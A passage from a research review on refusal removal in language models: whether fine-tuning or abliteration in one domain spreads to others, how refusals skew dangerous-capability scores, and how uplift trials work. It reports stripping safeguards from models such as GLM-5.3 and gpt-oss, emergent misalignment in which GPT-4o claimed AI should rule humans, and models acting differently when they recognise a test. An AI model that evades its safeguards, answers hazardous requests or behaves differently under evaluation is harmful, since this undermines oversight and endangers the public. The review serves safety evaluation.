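The strength of the transfer depends on how often the original model refused the copyright questions, which the text of the paper does not report. The model probably refused them less often than questions in the other categories, since Lermen and colleagues describe many of them as relatively benign. If direct training on copyright would also have cut refusals there to 0.6%, then T is about 0.88 for an original refusal rate of 95%, about 0.62 for a rate of 30%, and zero, meaning no transfer, for a rate of 12%.

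The remaining refusals may also have had little to do with safety. Lermen and colleagues' example of a copyright question asks for the full text of a newspaper article, which a model without web access usually can't supply. They searched for stock phrases such as "as an AI", so an answer saying the model couldn't access the article could count as a refusal. Joad and colleagues found that refusals based on a model's limitations often survive the removal of safety refusals. If some of the 12 were of this kind, the safety training had lost even more of its effect than a count of 12 would indicate.

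Copyright is not a hazard domain, and seven categories make a broad training set. A model trained to comply on seven subjects may generalise to an eighth more easily than a model trained on one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether training on cyberattacks alone would make a model answer hazardous biology questions.

### Training without any harmful requests

Researchers can also test for transfer by fine-tuning a model on harmless material and seeing which refusals weaken. The training set covers no hazard domain, so any rise in compliance with hazardous requests has carried over from the harmless training.

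*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports fine-tuning experiments on Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning consistently weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories of harm.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) found a similar pattern in newer models. It tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 11 categories of harm after fine-tuning them on reasoning and medical assistance. Llama's harmful answers increased in every category after both kinds of training. They increased most in malware, fraud and political campaigning, three of the four categories that had stood out in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen gave harmful answers in more categories than Llama before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made this worse.

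These results could support either side of the debate about shared refusal. Compliance rose in every category, as one would expect if harmless training weakens a general signal to refuse. The rise was uneven, which could mean that subject-specific signals protect some categories better than others. But a single shared mechanism could also produce this unevenness if it responds less strongly to milder requests. A request for campaign leaflets is less obviously harmful than a request for help with violence, so a slight weakening of the mechanism might be enough to make the model write the leaflets.

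If refusals of malware requests are among the first to disappear, a tester who tries only those requests on an altered model will overestimate how likely the model is to answer questions about other hazards.

Harmless training doesn't always weaken refusals, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers prepared four versions of a harmless training set, in which the original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests. They then trained models to answer the requests and tested the models on the 520 AdvBench instructions.

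Training made the models more harmful when they had previously refused more of the training requests. Training on the unmodified source data barely changed the harmfulness score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. A model apparently learns little about compliance from answering questions it would have answered anyway. When it learns to answer questions it used to refuse, even harmless ones, the change can carry over to harmful requests.

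This transfer is wide, since it goes from harmless subjects to harmful ones. It suggests that training a model to comply in one hazard domain would affect others too, because the model would originally have refused nearly all of those training requests. However, the published scores are averages over AdvBench, which covers many subjects but not biological weapons, so they do not show whether the effect would be as large for biology as for those subjects.

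### Altered versions of GLM-5.3

Lermen and colleagues' models are now three years old and far less capable than current ones. More recently, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3 and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the altered GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests and the altered Flash model refused 14%.

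*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the original GLM-5.3 had refused more than 90%. Refusals can therefore be almost as easy to remove from a highly capable model in 2026 as they were from Llama 2 in 2023.

The 6% appears to be an average over three tests. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports separate rates of about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. Each test contains harmful requests on many subjects, so these rates don't show how results differ between hazard domains.

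An average refusal rate across subjects can hide a subject in which the model still refuses every request. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests concern biology, and an altered model refuses all 5 of them and 1 of the other 95. Its overall refusal rate is 6%, the same as that of a model that refuses 6% of requests in every subject. The first pattern would be strong evidence that refusal depends on the subject, while the second would suggest that a few refusals survived at random.

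The closest available figure for a single domain comes from a separate test with harmful cyber requests, in which Kumari reports that the altered GLM-5.3 engaged with every request. That test measured engagement with a task, while the three collections were used to measure refusals of individual questions. The difference may therefore come from the form of the request, and the results don't establish that abliteration removed all the cyber refusals or that the remaining 6% concern other subjects.

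The altered GLM-5.3 refused 10 percentage points more of the requests in StrongREJECT than in HarmBench, even though abliteration does not involve training on some subjects and leaving out others. Lermen and colleagues found a similar gap, about 11 points, between copyright and the trained categories. A gap of that size can evidently arise from differences between two sets of questions, so the copyright result may not reflect a limit on transfer.

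### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a narrow change with broad effects involves insecure code rather than hazardous questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, the user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The training set contained nothing about ethics, politics or the treatment of people.

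The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed hostile aims or gave harmful advice. Some included the claim that AI systems should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o did not give such answers.

This result shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour far outside that subject. It is sometimes also taken as evidence that a model trained to comply in one hazard domain will comply in all of them, but the behaviour that spread was volunteering harmful content nobody had asked for. A model with its refusals removed behaves differently, because it supplies harmful content on request and can otherwise behave normally.

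To test the difference, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model to accept harmful requests. It complied with them far more often than the copy trained on flawed code, which still refused most of them. The new copy also gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so a model's loss of refusals and this kind of misalignment can occur largely independently.

Another of their comparisons is more useful for designing a transfer test. They changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the model trained on it did not become misaligned, so what the model learned depended on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as their subject. If the same holds for refusals, a model trained on cyberattack requests that look like authorised security work might learn to help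 security professionals and still refuse requests about pathogens, whereas a model trained on openly criminal requests might learn to help with anything. A transfer test would have to keep the apparent purpose the same in every domain to separate its effect from the effect of the subject.

### Political refusals

García-Ferrero and colleagues removed political refusals from a Qwen model and found that it still refused harmful requests, so the change to one kind of refusal did not spread to the other.

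García-Ferrero and colleagues got a model to discuss banned political topics without also getting it to help with crimes. This need not contradict the strong transfer in Llama 2, because they set out to change only the political refusals and they steered the model's internal activity instead of fine-tuning it. Their result shows that someone who wants to separate the two kinds of refusal can do so, but not what would happen if someone fine-tuned a model on political questions without trying to protect its other refusals.

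It also does not show that refusals about biology could be separated as easily from refusals about cyberattacks. Models refuse both kinds of request because they are dangerous, which may not be why they refuse political ones.

The safety tests also have a political category, "political campaigning," but it covers misuse of a model for political persuasion. Refusals in this category weakened easily in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3. The two sets of results don't conflict, because a model can refuse to write targeted propaganda and still discuss a massacre that its developer's government denies, or do the reverse.

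### Mixed training sets

Many experiments cannot measure transfer because their training examples already cover the domains tested later. In a typical case, *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful examples from a collection with many categories, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from nearly zero to more than 96% in all five. This shows that fine-tuning can remove almost all refusals, but measuring transfer would have required leaving some categories out of the training data.

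The same researchers also developed a defence against harmful fine-tuning and tested it on four other collections of harmful requests. Such tests are useful, but a new collection may not cover a new domain. If both collections contain questions about malware, a model trained on one is tested on a familiar subject in the other. The high compliance rates that Dombrowski and colleagues found on dangerous biology requests have the same limitation, because their training set already included biological requests.

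Researchers who wanted to exclude biology would have to check each example individually, because leaving out a category by name could miss relevant questions filed elsewhere. A category called "illegal activity" may include questions about drugs, which involve chemistry, and one called "physical harm" may include questions about poisons. Lermen and colleagues put most of their biological questions under "miscellaneous".

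### Disagreements between graders

Researchers usually test altered models with thousands of requests, so they rely on automatic graders. One kind searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request" and counts any answer without one as compliance. Another is a separate AI model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a grader that looks for stock refusal phrases and an AI grader both judged 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and they disagreed on 9,653 of them (10.6%). In 8,917 of those cases, the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but the AI grader still rated it safe. One such answer told the user to be kind and respectful to other people online, which is no help to a malicious user.

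Errors like these matter more because they were more common in some models than in others. When the researchers fine-tuned some models while holding parts of them fixed, the AI grader rated 535 of 1,800 answers safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. That is about 30%, nearly three times the overall rate of disagreement. A transfer test could have the same problem if a model trained on cyberattacks responded to biology requests with vague advice about safety. Measured transfer would then be complete with a phrase search but zero with an AI grader.

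Lists of phrases also have to fit the model. Lermen and colleagues used 11 phrases for Llama 2 but needed a different, longer list for Mistral's Mixtral model. A list that misses a model's usual way of refusing will overstate that model's compliance.

Fine-tuning can also make a model incoherent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent answers for which automatic safety judgments were unreliable. If harmful training in one domain makes a model incoherent in another, a grader might wrongly record its answers there as refusals or as compliance. Human graders who judge the content of answers avoid most of these problems, because they consider what an answer would give the person who asked for it.

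### Domains that a model seldom refused

Transfer is impossible to measure in a domain where the original model already complied. Before anyone altered it, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of requests in the standard collections, but the official release refused none of Irregular's 13 cyberattack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The unaltered gpt-oss likewise never refused in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. If someone fine-tuned either model on biology requests and it then complied with all of these cyber tasks, the fine-tuning would not be the cause.

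If a model complies with 97% of cyber requests at the start and 99% after direct training, the denominator of T is only 2 percentage points, so a single answer in a 100-question test would change T by 0.5.

How often the original model refuses depends on the form of the request as well as its subject. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious cyber request in Anthropic's tests, even though it carried out Irregular's multi-step attacks without objection. Perhaps a practical task in a simulated network looks more like ordinary security work than a blunt question does. A researcher could therefore find a lot of transfer to cyberattack with one set of requests and none with another, because the original model already complies with the second set.

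For models like these, it makes more sense to train on cyberattack requests and look for a change in biology. But that requires a model that already refuses most hazardous biology questions, and not all of them do. According to NIST, CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the previous Z.ai model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. The same amount of training could therefore raise biology compliance a lot in one of the American models and only a little in GLM-5.2, because GLM-5.2 refused fewer of these questions before the training.

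## How refusals distort dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to measure the best performance a model can give. Refusals interfere with this, because a model gets credit for a question only if it attempts an answer and the answer is right:

P(credit) = P(attempt) × P(correct, given an attempt)

Suppose a model could answer 80% of a test's questions correctly but refuses 60% of them. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores about 32%. The tester might then switch to a version with refusals removed, which attempts every question. If removing refusals also damaged the model, it might score only 50%. Both scores understate what the original model could do.

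### Refusals scored as wrong answers

The clearest example is gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI tried to make as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The release version scored 0.0 on a long-answer test about biological threats because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues report that other models also refused, but that they got around those refusals before scoring them. The raw scores therefore made gpt-oss look less knowledgeable than all its rivals. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further on biology, it beat the experts' approximate score.

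Refusals sometimes prevent a tester from scoring a model. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, could not complete a cyber benchmark with Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, which fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked relatively few sensitive biology questions. The Next Web puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but an unfinished benchmark can't support the cyber half of that comparison. If SaferAI had counted the refusals as failures, GLM-5.2 would probably have looked more capable at cyberattacks than Opus 4.7.

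A model may also refuse more often when it treats a request as a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 43% when it treated the request as a test of its abilities, and 80% when it treated the request as a test of its safety.

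These figures are correlations, so they don't establish that recognising a test causes the model to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri chose the 55 requests that most often led the model to mention a test, and requests that look like safety tests may also be more blatantly harmful. But if recognising a test does cause some of the refusals, a tester who scores those refusals as failures will underestimate what an ordinary user could get from the model.

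### Rules for scoring a refusal

A tester can count a refusal as a failure, leave it out of the average, or report it separately, and the choice can change a model's score. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests of how well models persuade and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven of the tests came from academic studies. Five of those studies did not mention refusals, one counted them as failed attempts, and one measured them as a separate outcome.

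Some of the tests involve honest argument, such as defending an opinion on a social issue, and others involve manipulation. In one manipulative test, the model plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into donating money. In another, it tries to get its partner to say a codeword without noticing. Most combinations of model and test had no refusals, and the refusals that did occur were mostly on the manipulative tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game, and both it and gpt-oss refused nearly every con.

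Dementaviciute and colleagues compared how the tests ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They left out one test because its results were unreliable. Across the other eight, the average correlation was 0.25 when they scored refusals as zero and 0.34 when they excluded refusals and empty answers. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the disagreement between the tests, but most of it remains after those responses are excluded.

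Agreement was lowest among the most capable models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models the researchers ran themselves, and 0.00 among the five leading models they accessed through the developers' services. Safety frameworks focus mainly on leading models like these.

These figures count only open refusals. A model can also decline a task by doing a different one, such as correcting a false claim that a user asked it to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64% of its paragraphs on one test, though it almost never refused openly. When it did argue for the false claim, it convinced the other model 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for the 15 models. A low score on this test often meant that a model had declined, openly or not. The correlation between how often models declined and their scores was −0.81.

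Excluding refusals can also distort the score, because models may refuse the hardest tasks. Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and a model can complete 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If it refuses all the hard tasks, it scores 45% when refusals count as failures and 90% when the tester excludes them. The tester cannot work out the correct 60% from the refusing model alone.

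Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. Persuasion is not one of the usual hazard domains, but tests in biology, chemistry and cyberattack should also report refusals separately. Otherwise, a score of 45% could come from a model that attempted every task and often failed, or from one that refused half the tasks and did very well on the rest.

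### The same questions with and without options

Multiple-choice tests seem to avoid the problem, because models almost never refuse them. Researchers have usually thought this is because the questions are mild. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that the format also matters.

The researchers took all 3,668 questions in WMDP and made an open-ended version of each by removing the four options. They reworded questions that depended on the options, such as "Which of the following...", which made up 31% of the biology questions, 43% of the chemistry questions and 13% of the cyber questions. They gave both versions to two safety-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Llama answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times, and the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases.

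The models usually did not refuse the open questions either. Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 answers (about 10%) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (about 1.3%). But Llama's refusals were concentrated on certain questions, and it refused some of them in most of its ten attempts. When the researchers gave it the same questions with answer options, it almost always chose one.

The model also chose the correct letter about as often for the questions it usually refused as for those it never refused, and at least as often in several domains. The refusals therefore did not show where the model's knowledge ended. Epifantsev and colleagues did not grade the open answers, so their results do not show whether the models were as accurate without answer options as with them.

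The instruction to reply with a single letter stopped the refusals, not the options themselves. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but got right as multiple choice, the probability that it would begin a refusal was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without specifying an answer format. The probability fell to about 0.05 when the prompt also told Llama to reply with a single letter, as multiple-choice tests usually do. The result was the same for three wordings of the instruction, and the same kind of instruction made Qwen commit to a letter too.

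Epifantsev and colleagues then looked inside the models with a tuned lens, a tool that estimates from each layer which token the model will output. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero. With open questions, the signal to refuse built up gradually from about layer 11 in Llama and grew stronger for questions the model usually refused.

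The refusal direction gave similar results in Llama. At layer 11, activations on the open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction. When the same questions came with answer options, the similarity was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Plainly harmful requests reached 0.34, so even the open WMDP questions produced a fairly weak refusal signal. Removing the refusal direction barely changed which multiple-choice answers the model chose, which suggests that the direction carries little of the knowledge needed to answer.

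To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal, but only weakly, because the altered model still picked a letter far more often than it refused.

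The internal evidence from Qwen is weaker still. Its activations had almost no similarity to the refusal direction in either format, and the comparison included only 67 refused questions. Disabling the equivalent heads did not bring refusals back. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to Llama. The behavioural result is stronger, since both models refused few multiple-choice questions.

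A multiple-choice score measures whether a model can pick the correct answer from a short list. It does not measure whether the model would answer the same question from a user, who seldom supplies possible answers, or whether it could produce the answer without a list to choose from. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, for instance, scored lower on biology questions when it could not compare the options.

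WMDP cannot measure whether compliance carries over from one hazard domain to another, because a safety-trained model already answers almost every question in all three parts of the test. Fine-tuning therefore has almost no refusals to remove.

### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues' rough estimate of danger is part of the Safety Gap Toolkit, which they released for testing open-weight models. They call the result effective dangerous capability:

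effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in this figure between the released model and the same model with its safeguards removed. Dombrowski and colleagues say a more direct test would pair realistic dangerous requests with correct answers from experts. They knew of no such test and thought publishing one could itself be a security risk.

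The toolkit measures accuracy by counting whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model was most likely to refuse. It measures compliance using open-ended requests that an AI model wrote: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. A separate AI grader decides whether the model complied.

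The table applies the formula to the WMDP biology scores of the largest and smallest Llama 3 models and of a model that guesses among the four options. The calculation assumes that each model complies with 5% of requests with its safeguards and 95% without them. The last column applies the formula to accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one.

| Model | Accuracy | 5% compliance | 95% compliance | 95% compliance, adjusted for guessing |
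|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Llama 3 | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Smallest Llama 3 | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Guessing | 25% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 |

Even a model that only guesses scores 0.24 if it complies with most requests. The adjustment removes that credit and widens the gap between the largest and smallest Llama models. The largest is about one and a half times as dangerous as the smallest by the toolkit's formula, and twice as dangerous after the adjustment.

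Multiplying accuracy by compliance also hides which one is low. A model with 80% accuracy and 25% compliance scores 0.20, the same as one with 25% accuracy and 80% compliance. If someone raises both models' compliance to 95%, the products become 0.76 and 0.24. For an open-weight model, whose refusals anyone can remove, the separate figures are more useful than the product.

In the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, the product for the original models stayed roughly constant as size increased, because larger models knew more but also refused more. After the researchers removed the safeguards, the product rose with size. A developer who tested only the released versions could therefore conclude that larger models were no more dangerous than smaller ones. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families are too few to establish a general pattern.

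The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous requests it answers as on WMDP. Results from Epifantsev and colleagues support this a little, since Llama was about as accurate on the WMDP questions it usually refused as on the rest. But all of those questions are much milder than requests for help with a weapon, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that models may do worse on such requests. A developer could cause this difference by removing the most hazardous documents from the training text but keeping the general biology. If the largest Llama model were right on only 50% of the dangerous requests it answered, its product at 95% compliance would be 0.48 instead of 0.81.

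### Damage from the alteration

Testing a model whose refusals have been removed avoids the problem of scoring refusals, but removing them can make the model worse at answering. Dombrowski and colleagues checked for this by asking models 100 harmless trivia questions and having another AI model rate the quality of their written answers. Llama models whose safeguards they had removed by fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, and the drop was smaller for larger models.

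WMDP accuracy hardly changed in the same models, so the multiple-choice test did not detect the damage. The toolkit's formula doesn't detect it either, because it uses WMDP to measure knowledge. A fine-tuned model could keep its accuracy, comply with nearly every request and get a very high product while writing noticeably worse answers than before.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered the quality of answers, which suggests that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself and not from the loss of refusals. To measure how much an alteration has degraded a model, a tester can compare its written answers to harmless questions before and after the change, since neither version should refuse those.

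The size of the loss also depends on how someone alters the model. Arditi and colleagues' models lost very little general ability when they stopped refusing. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, a far more capable model, and that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. Wallace and colleagues' altered gpt-oss also kept its GPQA score. GPQA is multiple choice, so it might not detect a decline in written answers, but the altered gpt-oss also did well on the long written biology test.

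Removing a model's refusals can damage its other abilities, which makes a test misleading for some purposes. If the tester wants to describe a particular altered model that people can already download, its poor answers are part of the correct result. But testing a clumsily altered model underestimates the worst that could come from publishing a set of weights, because someone more skilled could remove the refusals with less damage to the model's abilities.

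### How developers use helpful-only models

Developers have better options than outside testers. They can train a version of their own model to comply with every request, using the same methods and computing resources that produced the original, or test the model before the last stage of safety training. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that this lets developers measure ability separately from willingness to answer, whereas academic studies test released models, whose scores reflect both.

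When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the helpful-only o3, they treated o3's scores as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the public version of o3, for instance by bypassing its refusals. But a model altered for testing can differ from the public version in more than its refusals. The gpt-oss experiments used a version from shortly before the end of training, and Wallace and colleagues note that the figures are therefore not exactly comparable with those in the model card, although the two versions had similar final capabilities.

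Developers disclose different amounts about these tests. Anthropic reports the highest score that any version of Opus 5 reached, which is the right figure to compare with a danger threshold. But that score alone does not show how much of the model's ability the safeguards hold back. OpenAI published results for both the original gpt-oss model and the versions it had altered, so readers can see how much each score depended on refusals.

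Other developers had disclosed much less when Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed their publications in 2025. Meta said it had assessed chemical and biological risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, apparently without trying to remove the model's safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models. Paskov and colleagues' later review of 37 open-weight model families suggests that these gaps were still common in 2026.

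*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 paper by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, proposes that developers publish test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. If a model scores 3% on a dangerous-capability test with safeguards, a reader cannot tell whether it knows almost nothing or would score 70% without them. If people can use a model only through the developer's service, the result with safeguards describes what most users will encounter, and the result without them shows how much depends on those safeguards holding. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters more.

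### Whether one check covers every domain

Some helpful-only models, such as the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, still refuse, so a developer has to check that a model complies before relying on it. A check that uses only cyberattack requests is not enough for biology tests, because a model that passes it may still refuse biology requests. The experiments on transfer do not establish how many of these refusals might remain.

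Suppose a helpful-only model complies with 98% of cyberattack requests but refuses 30% of biology questions, and its developer assumes that it complies equally often in both fields. If the model could answer 60% of the biology questions correctly and refuses easy and hard ones equally often, it will score 42%. If the developer's safety threshold is 50%, the developer will wrongly conclude that the model's ability is below the threshold.

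A model that answers the questions in one test may still refuse those in another, even in the same domain. The release version of gpt-oss refused the long written questions about biological threats, but Wallace and colleagues saw few refusals on their tests of unwritten know-how and laboratory protocols, because those questions are not openly malicious. Checking for refusals only on the protocol tests would have wrongly suggested that the model would answer the questions about threats.

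A helpful-only model is therefore a valid stand-in only on tests where someone has checked its answers for refusals. This can take little extra work, since the developer already has the answers and can count the refusals in each test. But searching for stock phrases would miss indirect refusals, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections of false claims. Someone who knows the subject would have to read a sample of the low-scoring answers and separate those where the model tried and failed from those where it avoided the question.

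## How uplift over the internet is measured

Even a test that handles refusals correctly measures only what a model can write. To measure uplift, researchers run trials with human participants.

### The steps of a trial

Researchers first recruit people whose level of skill they know. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which participants planned fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part. Those in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. The researchers excluded people with no training because they could not act on a model's advice, and experts because they could already do much of the work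 without it.

The researchers then randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model. If participants could choose, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick the model, and the comparison would partly measure their motivation or skill. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance at the start, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

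All participants do the same task. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as test questions or ordinary laboratory work, or ask for a written plan that nobody carries out. Graders then mark the results without knowing who had a model. In the Amazon trial, staff deleted remarks such as "the LLM told me" before at least four experts graded each plan. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

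Participants, unlike graders, always know whether they have a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people for RAND who had run randomised trials or similar studies of AI. The interviewees warned that results can reflect what people expect of a model as well as what it can do. Drug trials avoid this problem by giving the comparison group a placebo, which has no equivalent in chatbot trials.

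### Why rare success is hard to study

The simplest measure of uplift is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the model / success rate with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people succeeded twice as often with it.

A second trial with different volunteers would produce a somewhat different ratio, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. If the interval includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that the model makes no difference. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

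Suppose 100 people try to build a working radio, 50 with a model and 50 without. Four succeed with the model and two without it. The risk ratio is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 10, so the model might have multiplied people's chances by ten or cut them by more than half. If the true success rates are 8% and 4%, a trial of this size has only about a 13% chance of detecting the difference. To raise that chance, called the trial's power, to the usual target of 80%, the researchers would need about 550 people in each group. If the radio were easier to build and the success rates were 80% and 40%, the ratio would still be 2, but two dozen people in each group would be enough.

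Almost everyone who tries to make a weapon fails, so more realistic trials need more participants. "No significant uplift" in a small trial can mean that the model did not help or that the trial was too small to detect the help. Researchers can gain statistical power by scoring each step separately, because more people complete some of the steps than all of them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ten participants, argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how a model changes what people do. Such descriptions can explain why a model helped. But the argument assumes that nobody currently needs a yes-or-no answer from these studies, and developers need something close to one when they compare models with danger thresholds before release.

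### Choices that change the answer

The result depends heavily on whether the model's safeguards are on. If they are, the trial measures both the model's knowledge and people's skill at getting past its refusals, so it will understate what they could do with a model whose refusals have been removed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that a test of maximum performance may require either a model without safeguards or help getting around them.

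Safeguards can also change during a study. One practitioner Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model began refusing far more requests after an update. The team could no longer get the earlier version. If this happens halfway through a trial, some participants will have used a different model from others.

Training in the use of AI can also affect measured uplift. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, participants often use models less than researchers expect, although some rely on them too much. Most practitioners consulted for the standard thought participants in tests of maximum performance should have AI training or already be familiar with the tools. An interviewee in the RAND study predicted that someone who had never used such a model would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. The danger from a published model could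 therefore grow as people learn to use it, even if nobody alters its weights.

Participants in the Amazon trial had six hours to write a plan, while a real attacker might have months. A longer trial is more realistic, but it gives the internet-only group more chances to use AI secretly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for that group. This helps isolate the effect of AI, but it also makes the group's internet less like the one most people now use.

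Researchers must also choose whether to test novices or experts. If novices nearly always fail without the model, a small rise in their success rate can produce a large risk ratio. Experts may gain more in absolute terms because they know how to use the model's answers, but a trial limited to novices cannot detect that gain.

Paskov and colleagues also collected remedies. Developers could keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study. Researchers could let participants in the comparison group admit to using AI without penalty, then exclude data from those who did. Neither remedy stops results from going out of date, since testing a newer model means recruiting new people. For commercial or security reasons, three of the 16 trials the interviewees discussed were not expected to be published. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the study provides little evidence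 about how developers run their own trials.

### RAND and OpenAI in 2024

In the first randomised trials, people planned biological attacks on paper. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND reported on 15 small teams, some with the internet alone and some also with a language model from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between teams with and without a model, with a p-value of 0.64 according to Gupta and colleagues. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in about 64% of such trials.

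With 15 teams, the exercise was likely to detect only a very large effect. The models also had their ordinary safeguards, and participants ran into refusals. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about what the same models could have added without refusals.

OpenAI's trial, by Patwardhan and colleagues, was larger, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. It compared using the internet alone with using the internet plus GPT-4. With GPT-4, experts' answers scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students' answers scored 0.25 points higher. These gains were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the higher chance of a false positive when testing many measures. Some participants used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, so refusals probably hindered them less than they hindered RAND's teams.

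The experts appeared to gain more than the students, although this difference may also be due to chance. Both trials tested models that are now far out of date, so their results are of little use for judging present risk.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains of any published trial of this kind. "In silico" means that participants worked only on computers. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and working without them. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. They typically did one longer task each and were randomly assigned to work with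 or without models.

People in the group with access to models could consult several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The last column below shows average scores.

| Task set | Subject | Time limit per task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
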